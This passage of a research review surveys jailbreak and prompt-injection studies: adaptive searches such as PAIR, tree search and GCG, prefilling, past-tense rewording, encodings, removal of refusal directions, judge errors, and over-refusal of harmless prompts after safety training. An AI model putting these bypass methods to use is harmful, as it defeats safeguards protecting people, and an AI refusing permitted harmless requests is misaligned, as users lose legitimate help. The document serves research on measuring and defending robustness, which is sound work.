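Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. On the static template, the fine-tuning made the model seven times as robust. Under search, it reduced the attack success rate only from 100 to 96 percent. The median number of queries the attacker needed rose from 14 to 37, but this increase matters little when the search is automated.

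A fixed test can also miss a real improvement. Spotlighting is a defense that marks off parts of the prompt so that the model can tell its user's instructions from outside text. The static template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without Spotlighting, so it couldn't be used to measure any benefit. Under search, the attack success rate was 75 percent without Spotlighting and 47 percent with it. Nasr and colleagues warn that search runs vary a lot, so some of this difference may be luck. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference to the success rate under search.

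The two columns of success rates are hard to compare because the attacker presumably sent the static template once per scenario, while the search had up to 800 tries. Zero successes in 80 single attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.7 percent. If the template worked 3.7 percent of the time in every scenario, an attacker who sent it 58 times in each would succeed at least once in 89 percent of them. To find out how much of the gap comes from adapting the attack and how much from repeated tries, a tester would have to resend the template as often as the search queried the model.

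The gap probably reflects adaptation as well as persistence. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the attacker did poorly at first and then improved dramatically after a few rounds of interaction, which wouldn't happen if it were only getting more chances. But the gap of 75 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini is an upper estimate of what adaptation contributed.

Large groups of human attackers can also outperform automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared its results with their search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison favors the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search had a single run. Three people each attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, and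 the other two did worse than the search. A single run of this search is therefore roughly as good as a skilled individual, and a large group of people could still break a model that withstands it.

### Three recent Claude models

Newer models do much better than Llama 2 did, but the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks remains. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four judged the response harmful.

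The campaign used four kinds of attack. Static obfuscation applies fixed transformations to the request, such as encoding the text. In one-shot persuasion, the attacking model rewrites the request once to make it more persuasive, without seeing any response. The other two are PAIR and tree search (Tree of Attacks with Pruning).

| Attack | Adapts to responses | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
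| Static obfuscation | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR (some of the requests) | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Tree search | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Tree search broke at least eight times as many requests as static obfuscation did against Opus 4.8. Tree search succeeded 667 times and obfuscation 80 times, and some of those 80 successes may have been on the same request. For Fable 5 the counts are 393 and 17, a ratio of at least 23. The success rates above overstate the difference, at about 50 times for Opus 4.8, because they have different denominators. Franco counted each of six obfuscating transformations as a separate attempt, which gives 46,956 attempts, but counted a whole tree search as one attempt however many prompts it tried.

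It isn't clear how much of this remaining difference comes from adapting to the target. A little over half of the tree search's successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came at the first step, when the search had little or no feedback. One-shot persuasion, which uses no feedback, did nearly as well as tree search against Fable 5.1. Unlike static obfuscation, tree search adapts to the target and uses a capable language model to write new prose for each request. The language model's writing seems to matter more than the adaptation against Fable 5.1. Against Fable 5, persuasion almost never worked and tree search worked 5 percent of the time, so the extra attempts and feedback evidently helped.

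Franco also found that, across tree search and persuasion, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty response to 91 percent of attempts and Fable 5 to only 56 percent. Among the tree-search attempts that got a response, the success rates were 10.1 percent for Opus 4.8 and 9.7 percent for Fable 5, so most of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from not replying. The success rates over all attempts are the right ones for judging the risk, because an attacker gains nothing from an empty reply. The rates among answered attempts are better evidence of how well a model's training holds up once it starts to answer, but they are only a rough guide because the models didn't answer the same set of prompts.

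The newest of the three models was the least robust overall, though this may be partly because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. The models were also weak on different topics. Tree search succeeded on 11.4 percent of cybersecurity requests against Opus 4.8 but on about 1 percent against each Fable model. Against Fable 5.1, pooled tree search and persuasion attacks succeeded on 45.6 percent of requests about psychological manipulation. A test set curated from Opus 4.8's failures would contain many cybersecurity attacks and make Fable 5.1 look safer than it is.

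### How a search exploits its judge

A search gives the judge many more chances to be wrong than a fixed test does. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer to some request, but the judge mistakenly flags a fraction $q$ of its harmless answers. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the judge reports at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six current judges on the same human-labeled responses. The best judge, JADES, wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of the failed attacks in one dataset as successes. At that rate, a fixed test that makes one attempt at a request has a 5.8 percent chance of recording a false success, while a search that makes 50 attempts has a 95 percent chance of recording at least one.

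A judge's mistakes aren't independent in practice, and it is less likely to misread a flat refusal than a rambling half-answer, so 95 percent is too pessimistic for a model that refuses cleanly. But the same judge adds far more false successes to a search than to a fixed test, so using one judge for both widens the measured gap rather than cancelling the error.

A search that uses the judge's score to choose its next prompt makes this worse, because it favors prompts that the judge scores too high. Earlier experiments with Rainbow Teaming had this problem when Llama Guard decided which prompts to keep. Nasr and colleagues had a similar problem with a reinforcement-learning attacker meant to make a model output a particular phrase. The attacker learned that the model is likely to echo a string repeated many times, which earned a high score but revealed nothing about the defense.

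Franco's two-stage judging gives some idea of the size of the effect. A fast scorer flagged apparent successes during each attack, and the five-judge panel reviewed them later. Against Opus 4.8, the panel upheld 55 percent of the flagged successes for one-shot persuasion and 54 percent for tree search, but only 15.5 percent for PAIR, which ran eight parallel conversations of up to twelve rounds, or up to 96 attempts per request. PAIR's success rate was therefore more than six times as high under the fast scorer as under the panel.

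Franco's version of PAIR stopped as soon as the scorer flagged a success. If the scorer was wrong, the search ended before it could find an attack that worked, and the panel recorded a failure. The panel's success rate for PAIR may therefore be too low, even though the fast scorer's was much too high.

The two classifiers in Samvelyan and colleagues' JailbreakBench experiment gave very different results as well. Of the 1,000 prompts, Llama Guard classified 66 as successful and the benchmark's own classifier 8. No human labeled those responses, so it's unclear which classifier was more accurate. In a separate experiment on cybersecurity, an automatic judge rated every attack in the archives successful on all four target models. Human experts put the rate at 94 and 92 percent for the two smaller models and 80 percent for the two larger ones. The same kind of automatic judge had guided the search,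 so the search was built to produce perfect scores.

The main safety results hold up better. Four of the researchers labeled 100 responses to prompts from the archives without knowing how the automatic judges had rated them. On average they found 70 percent unsafe, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4 and 77 percent for Llama Guard. These rates are lower than 92 percent because the sample included runs with the old safety prompt. GPT-4 played no part in the search, and there is no sign that its ratings exaggerated the results. Using a judge only for the final count seems to be an effective precaution.

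### When two success rates can be compared

An attack's success rate can be misleading even when the judge applies its criterion correctly, if the criterion is wrong. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that many researchers counted an attack as successful as long as the model didn't refuse. One attack had a published success rate of 43 percent against GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

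Their alternative judge scores how useful the response would be to an attacker:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A response that complies but is useless scores near zero. To compare this judge with others, Souly and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, and the judge from the original PAIR paper overstated it by 0.15. HarmBench's classifier and the StrongREJECT judge were both within about 0.01 of the human ratings on average.

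Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on three models from 2023 and 2024. Most scored poorly, and none averaged more than about 0.75 on any model. But an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would average at least 0.95 on all three. Choosing among the same prompts after seeing the results is already a small search. Some of the increase will be judge error, since taking the highest of 37 scores also favors scores that the judge mistakenly set too high.

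One reason for the empty answers is that jailbreaks can make a model less capable. An uncensored model, which had no refusals to overcome, gave worse answers when harmful requests were wrapped in the more effective jailbreaks. GPT-4o also did worse on ordinary exam questions wrapped in the same way. This effect has since shrunk. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its benchmark performance, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 percent at its highest reasoning setting. An attacker who gets past the refusals of the strongest models is therefore more likely to get a competent answer, and empty answers should inflate success rates less than they did in 2024.

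Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first is that the rates must be estimates of comparable quantities, which rules out setting a single attempt against the best of several hundred. The second is that each measurement must be valid, meaning that the test requests really are harmful and the judge's errors don't distort the comparison. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate for single attempts, the expected measured rate is

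$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge detects and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly flags.

In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. On the first model, it detects 76 percent of the successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of the failures, so the measured success rate is 46 percent. On the second, it detects 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent, so the measured rate is 60 percent. The second model looks considerably less safe, although the two are equally safe.

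The same thing can happen with two kinds of attack on one model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attacks that append meaningless strings may confuse the model into producing incoherent text, and common judges sometimes mistake such text for a harmful answer. A judge that someone has validated on the responses to a curated set may therefore have a different error rate on the responses to a search. Mu's results suggest that this is a practical problem. One of the datasets leaves out refusals and keeps only the responses that are hard to classify. On that dataset, JailbreakBench's judging method still had an accuracy of 85.5 percent, but more than a third of the successes it reported were ones that humans had labeled as failures. (Mu ran this method with a different underlying model from the original.)

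In Franco's data, the success rate depends heavily on how many of the five judges must agree. For tree search and persuasion combined, the rate against Opus 4.8 is 10.4 percent if one judge's vote is enough, 5.8 percent if four must agree, and 1.4 percent if all five must. Fable 5 looks the most robust of the three models under every rule, but Opus 4.8 looks less robust than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough and more robust if three or more are required.

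Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as harm. Franco read a sample of confirmed successes and found that about a fifth began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing. Some of these declined to help with manipulation and then listed the tactics as things to watch out for. Franco argues that such answers are jailbreaks because they deliver what the attacker wanted. That is reasonable if the list is detailed enough to use, but the same list could be a good answer to someone who is being manipulated. A developer who trains a model to give safe partial answers would want more of these responses, and under Franco's rule the increase would count as a decline in robustness.

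Judge error can't explain the whole gap. In AgentDojo, software checks whether the model carried out the planted instruction, so no judge has to decide whether a response is harmful. That check sometimes failed, and human adjudicators handled the disputed cases in the competition, but it leaves much less room for interpretation. Even with this check, the static template succeeded 5 percent of the time against Meta SecAlign, and the search succeeded 96 percent of the time. Prompt injection is a different problem from refusing harmful requests. For refusals, the nearest equivalent is the transfer experiment on Llama 2-chat 7B, in which Llama Guard judged both the 1 percent and the 95 percent results. Llama Guard's rate was only 7 points above the human rate on the labeled sample, so most of the 94-point difference must be real.

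## The first explanation: refusal is a shallow feature

One explanation for the gap between fixed tests and search is that refusal depends on a small part of what a model computes, and a search can learn to avoid triggering it. The argument has three premises:

1. Refusal depends on a small mechanism in the model.
2. Some prompts keep a harmful request intact without triggering that mechanism.
3. A search that rewards compliance will find those prompts, which is why it succeeds where fixed attacks fail.

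Researchers have published a lot of evidence for the first premise and very little for the third. They use "shallow" in two senses. Refusal training might affect only the first few words of a response, or refusal might depend on only one direction in the model's internal activity. A model could have either weakness without the other.

### Depth in the output

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that refusal training mainly changes how a response begins. Llama 2-chat 7B began 96.1 percent of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and text that starts by declining rarely goes on to comply. The base version of Llama 2, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful responses 68.6 percent of the time. When Qi and colleagues made it start with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between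 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase. Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its first few tokens.

To find out whether real models had learned this shortcut, Qi and colleagues used another model to write a harmful answer $y$ to each instruction $x$. They gave the base model and the refusal-trained model the instruction and the first $k-1$ tokens of that answer, and compared their predictions for the next token:

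$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $D_k$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when the two models make identical predictions. In both the Llama and Gemma models, $D_k$ was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. After the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the refusal-trained model continued it much as the base model would.

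The training methods themselves help explain this. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

If training drives the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even if the second factor is still one. In reinforcement learning, a model that never writes $h_1$ is never penalized for what would follow it. People who write example refusals also have no reason to write one that starts with half of a harmful answer.

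An attacker who controls the start of the response can skip the protected part by prefilling it with the beginning of a harmful answer. Prefilling five tokens gave an attack success rate of 42.1 percent on Llama 2-chat, and prefilling 40 tokens gave 57 percent.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained the model on responses that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary harmless ones. Half the time the response to a harmful request was a refusal from the start, and otherwise the refusal followed 1 to 100 tokens of harmful text. This training raised $D_k$ at later positions and cut the success rate of five-token prefilling to 2.8 percent. It also cut the success rate of GCG, the search that uses a model's gradients to adjust a suffix, from 65.6 to 19 percent on one set of requests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*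 (2026) reports a similar effect from preference training that presents examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 was 2.7 times as strong as with standard training, and the models resisted prefilling better.

Most searches, however, including PAIR and Rainbow Teaming, change only the prompt and let the model write its own first token. Shallow training explains why a model continues a harmful answer once it has begun one, but not how the search gets it to begin. GCG also changes only the prompt, but it looks for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening more likely. After the remedial training, an agreeable opening leads less reliably to a harmful answer, so GCG may do worse partly because it optimizes for the opening rather than the whole answer. A search whose judge reads the whole response wouldn't have that problem.

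Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, provide a better test. They applied this kind of training to five models and ran new searches against each retrained model. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used AutoDAN, an evolutionary search that scores prompts by how likely they make a harmful response. They also gave each model 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and measured how often it answered. The table gives percentages before and after the training.

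| Model | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58 → 3.5 | 3 → 0 | 11 → 9 | 72 → 30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.5 → 8.5 | 0 → 0 | 18.5 → 4.5 | 98 → 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 59.5 → 8 | 89.5 → 0 | 31 → 5.5 | 98 → 40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40 → 23.5 | 81 → 64.5 | 32 → 31.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46 → 43 | 19 → 0 | 27 → 10 | 94 → 98 |

PAIR became much less effective against Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, but those models then refused most of the harmless prompts. Many searches will fail against a model that refuses anything that looks suspicious, even if its refusals are no deeper than before. The result for Qwen2.5 14B is more encouraging, because PAIR's success rate fell by almost two-thirds without any increase in over-refusal. But GCG did nearly as well against it as before, and the model's score on a conversation test dropped from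 7.0 to 4.8 out of 10. The training seems to have had little effect on refusals of any kind in Gemma 2 9B.

Some recent failures don't fit the token-depth account. In some of the successful attacks that Franco read, the Claude models opened cautiously and then supplied the harmful content anyway, which should be unlikely under that account.

### One direction in the activations

The other meaning of "shallow" concerns a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that correspond to concepts. To find a direction for refusal, they average the activations $h(x)$ over a set of harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

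$$r=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harm}}}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{safe}}}h(x).$$

A difference in averages shows only that the direction correlates with refusal. Interventions on the activations, first reported in 2024 for 13 open chat models, provide evidence that it causes refusal. Removing the component along $r$ makes a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and adding $r$ while it processes a harmless request makes it refuse. Coalson and Hong repeated the removal on four models, and harmful responses rose sharply in all of them. These interventions require access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send prompts can't use them directly.

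Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute the idea that there is only one such direction. Instead of subtracting averages, they used optimization to look for any direction that controls refusal when added or removed. They found whole regions of them, which they call cones. A cone consists of all the combinations

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i b_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

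of a few perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_n$, excluding zero. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although some directions in the larger cones worked poorly.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also required that removing one direction not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. They found several directions that came close to meeting this requirement. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together disabled refusal more often than removing the original direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and for lack of ability, and found a different direction for each. However, steering a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal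 and over-refusal.

These objections barely weaken the first premise. Five dimensions are very few when a model's activations have thousands, and having several directions doesn't make refusal redundant if removing one of them disables it. Coalson and Hong call such a mechanism "fail-open", because a partial failure leads to compliance instead of refusal. The objections matter more for repairs, since an attacker may still be able to target other directions after one is protected.

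### Recognizing harm and refusing

The second premise holds only if a request can remain recognizably harmful without triggering a refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations cluster by whether the instruction is harmful. A few tokens later, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's message, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

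To show that the two directions do different things, they asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of the authors' online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal, since a model that was really refusing would decline the question. The authors replied that the refusal direction may act at a shallower level, by eliciting words that express refusal. If so, it is closer to a tendency to produce certain words than to a decision to decline, which fits the first premise well.

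Some of the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues tested lowered the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal largely intact, as the second premise predicts. But *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models examined. Such an attack makes the model fail to recognize the request as harmful in its new form, rather than bypassing a shallow refusal mechanism. That failure is closer to the problem of mismatched generalization.

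Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their trained versions to find where refusal training makes a difference. A simple classifier could already separate harmful from harmless prompts using the base models' activations, and training didn't consistently make this easier. But in all 18 pairs, training strengthened the contribution of the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time) toward refusal words when the prompt was harmful. The median share of this contribution from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23 to 64 percent. Refusal training seems mostly to connect a distinction the base model could already make to a set of words for declining, and to do so in the late layers. The classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses this information, though, only that it is present.

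Models also seem to retain this information about harm while they are complying. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful response. The activations at those tokens clearly indicated harm, and the signal was stronger the later in the response the tokens were inserted.

Reasoning models might be less vulnerable, because writing out their thinking before they answer gives them more time to use this information. But reasoning did not spread refusal over more of the output in the six Qwen models that Weng and colleagues tracked. Harmfulness stayed readable throughout the reasoning, while the contribution toward refusal words was weak until just before the visible answer. It then jumped to a median of 16.8 on the paper's scale, compared with 13.9 when reasoning was switched off.

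That result depends partly on how they measured refusal. Their score compares the probability of refusal words with that of compliance words, and a model is unlikely to write "sorry" halfway through its reasoning. The score might barely change even if the model had already concluded that a request broke its rules. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains models to recall the rules while they reason, so reasoning could make the decision more robust even if the refusal itself still appears all at once.

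### Refusal as an outlier behavior

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that refusals are fragile because they are formulaic. They collected two models' responses to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 ordinary instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for more than 20 percent of responses to harmful instructions, compared with about 1 percent for ordinary ones. Half of Llama 3 8B's responses to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information".

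They then fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, with a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or with a response written for that request. The model learned the fixed refusal about as fast as the unrelated sentence, and reproduced either almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, even on harmful requests it had never seen. This model would get a nearly perfect score on the mildest test of generalization, new prompts from the same distribution, by producing one string whenever a prompt looked harmful.

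Zhang and colleagues recommend training on responses that explain what is wrong with the specific request. With one dataset, Mistral 7B trained this way gave harmful answers to 10.5 percent of plain harmful requests, compared with 23.9 percent when trained on fixed refusals. But when they fine-tuned the models further on ordinary data, the rates rose to 70.1 and 86.5 percent. These experiments support the first premise more than the third, because they measure how easily later training erases refusals. Refusals that are easy to erase this way may still be hard to avoid by changing the prompt.

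### What attacks found by search do to these features

If a search succeeds by avoiding the refusal mechanism, its successful attacks should leave traces in the model's activations. Several 2026 experiments tested this on attacks produced by PAIR.

Coalson and Hong found that six kinds of attack, including PAIR and AutoDAN, all lowered the activation of the refusal direction, by up to 83 percent. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured harmfulness and refusal separately in Llama 3.1 8B and found instead that successful PAIR attacks activated the refusal direction and suppressed the harmfulness direction. A hand-written template that gives the model a persona did the opposite, and an attack that disguises the request as code suppressed both. Weng and colleagues found that PAIR and AutoDAN left harmfulness partly recognizable but produced only a weak push toward refusal. GCG left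 that push at nearly its normal level and succeeded less often.

| Measurement | Harmfulness signal under PAIR | Refusal signal under PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Coalson and Hong | Not measured separately | Lowered |
| Chua and colleagues | Suppressed | Active |
| Weng and colleagues | Partly retained | Weak |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from which layers the researchers measured. Chua and colleagues used a late layer, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. Coalson and Hong averaged over all layers, including middle ones where Chua and colleagues found the two directions closely aligned, so their refusal measure may include some harmfulness. If Chua and colleagues are right about PAIR, it makes the request look harmless, and the model complies even though the refusal direction is active. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that this one direction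 determines whether a model refuses.

Agreement among the measurements wouldn't establish the cause either. Researchers calculate the refusal direction by comparing prompts the model refuses with prompts it answers. A successful attack is by definition a prompt it answers, so we would expect the refusal signal to be low on most of them. A low signal could mean that the attack suppressed the refusal mechanism, or that something earlier went wrong and the mechanism had nothing to respond to. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) proposes a way to find safety features that a jailbreak has suppressed, which methods that look only at active features would miss. This yields more candidate causes, but each needs its own causal test.

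### The experiment that would test the third premise

A suitable experiment would start with a black-box search, such as PAIR or Rainbow Teaming, which uses only the model's responses. For each successful attack, the researcher would measure the refusal signal that the same request produces when stated plainly, then run the attack again with the signal restored to that level. If the attack worked by suppressing the refusal signal, the model should now refuse.

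The experiment needs two controls. The first changes the activations by the same amount in a random direction, to test whether any large disturbance stops the harmful answer. The second puts a harmless request in the same wrapping and restores its refusal signal to the level it has without the wrapping. The model should still answer this request. Without the second control, a positive result would mean little, because adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse anything.

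A stricter version of the test would hold the refusal signal throughout the search at the level it has when the request is stated plainly. If the search then needed far more queries to find an attack, its earlier success would have depended on avoiding the feature. If it found other attacks just as quickly, the shallow feature would not explain the model's vulnerability.

Nobody seems to have run either version on attacks found by black-box search, though some experiments come close. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports adding the harmfulness direction back during prefilling attacks on two models. This increased refusals by 34 and 17 percentage points more than adding a random direction did, so the harmfulness direction itself has an effect. But in a related intervention, random directions accounted for a third to a half of the total effect, and no combination of layer and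 strength restored refusal selectively. Replacing the full activations restored refusal every time, but this isn't decisive because activations from harmless prompts did the same.

Wollschläger and colleagues gave GCG an extra reward for suppressing one of their independent refusal directions, and the resulting suffixes succeeded 36 percent of the time. This is good evidence for the second premise, since it shows that text alone can suppress such a direction. It can't show that a search would do this without the extra reward, or without the access GCG had to the model's gradients.

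Chua and colleagues instead changed the model with a training method, HARC, that makes the harmfulness and refusal directions activate together, so that an attack can't easily suppress only one. HARC cut PAIR's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 47 to 6 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which didn't target either direction, cut it to 4.7 percent. But the HARC model wrongly refused only 3.5 percent of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 23.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Linking the two directions made refusals more precise but wasn't necessary for resisting PAIR. The code attack, which suppresses both signals, still succeeded 29 percent of the time, down from 35 percent. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat their method.

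The best evidence for the third premise comes from Coalson and Hong's own training method, which builds redundancy into refusal. They find a direction whose removal disables refusal, block it, and train the model to refuse without it. They repeat this ten times, keeping all the earlier directions blocked. When they removed all ten directions from Llama 3 8B, harmful responses rose only from 0 to 1 percent. For comparison, they trained a version that blocked only the newest direction in each round, so the model could rely on earlier ones again. Removing all ten directions from that version raised harmful responses to 97 percent.

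On Gemma 2 2B, a set of four attacks that included fresh runs of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR succeeded about five times as often against the comparison version as against the other, although both answered harmless prompts at similar rates. Because the versions differed mainly in redundancy, this suggests that searches succeed more often when refusal depends on a few directions.

Redundancy isn't the only possible explanation. Blocking more directions disturbs the model more during training, and practice at refusing under disturbance might itself help. Latent adversarial training also disturbs activations, and its average attack success rate across the five models was nearly as low, at 2.1 percent compared with 1.6. In Llama 3 8B, the last five of the ten directions were almost inactive on harmful prompts, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in some way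 that a direction doesn't capture. Running PAIR against the comparison version with its refusal directions held at their plain-form levels would help distinguish these explanations.

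## The second explanation: gaps in the training distribution

A model with a robust refusal mechanism could still answer a harmful request if its refusal training never included requests in that form. On this explanation, a search finds failures that a fixed test set misses because the search can try forms of input that the developers didn't think of. If so, more varied training data should fix the problem.

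*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails: competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Only mismatched generalization concerns what the training data covered.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A prompt can set these goals against each other, for example by demanding a style of answer that leaves no room for a refusal. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives, and they trace it to the quantity that training maximizes. In InstructGPT, the OpenAI method they use as their example, that quantity is

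$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big].$$

The first term is the reward for good answers, which includes the reward for refusing. The second penalizes the model $\pi$ for moving away from an earlier version of itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the third rewards it for predicting ordinary text. Leaving out the third term, the best possible model satisfies

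$$\frac{\pi^*(c\mid x)}{\pi^*(d\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(d\mid x)}\;e^{-\Delta/\beta},$$

where $c$ is a harmful answer, $d$ is a refusal and $\Delta$ is the extra reward for refusing. Suppose these are the only two responses and $\Delta/\beta=7$. If the earlier model was equally likely to give either one, the trained model complies about one time in 1,100. If the prompt's wording made the earlier model 10,000 times as likely to comply as to refuse, the trained model complies 90 percent of the time. This holds even if the prompt was in the training data, so adding more examples wouldn't help unless the developer also changed the rewards or the penalty.

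Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining uses a much larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so the model learns to understand many forms of input that safety training doesn't cover. One example is Base64, a standard way to encode data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could follow instructions written in Base64, but its safety training probably included no inputs this unnatural.

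This explanation predicts that failures will cluster in forms of input that pretraining covered and safety training did not. Inputs that the model can't read should be fairly safe. When Wei and colleagues sent encoded requests to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3 percent of the outcomes were harmful and 91 percent were unclear, mostly because the model couldn't understand the input. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34 percent of the same requests. A more capable model can therefore be less safe on some forms of input, and Wei and colleagues argue that scaling up models won't solve the problem unless safety training expands with their abilities.

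Wei and colleagues tested 30 ways of presenting a request, using 32 requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. Claude v1.3 resisted nearly all the role-play attacks, including one that worked on 75 percent of the requests against GPT-4. There is some evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and it even refused a harmless request presented in the same way. Yet for every one of the 32 requests, at least one attack succeeded against it. Wei and colleagues call this an "adaptive attack", but it takes the best result for each request from a fixed list and involves no search.

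The explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence is indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their training data, so Wei and colleagues had to guess which forms it covered.

The most elaborate combination of techniques succeeded on 94 percent of the requests against GPT-4, far more than any simple technique. Gaps in coverage would explain this, because ten techniques have 1,023 possible combinations and developers can't train on them all. But the combination also included techniques based on competing objectives, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, report that combining known techniques let attacks on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b succeed in five of seven harm categories, up from one, but they used only 70 prompts.

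### Rewording requests in the past tense

A gap in coverage can be as simple as a change of tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench 20 times as a question about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1 percent of the original requests. For 88 percent of them, it complied with at least one rewording, as judged by GPT-4. The figure was 65 percent with a second judge and 73 percent with a third.

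Most of this increase came from a single rewording, which already succeeded 57 percent of the time. The rest came from repeated sampling, not adaptive search, because the rewording model never saw GPT-4o's answers.

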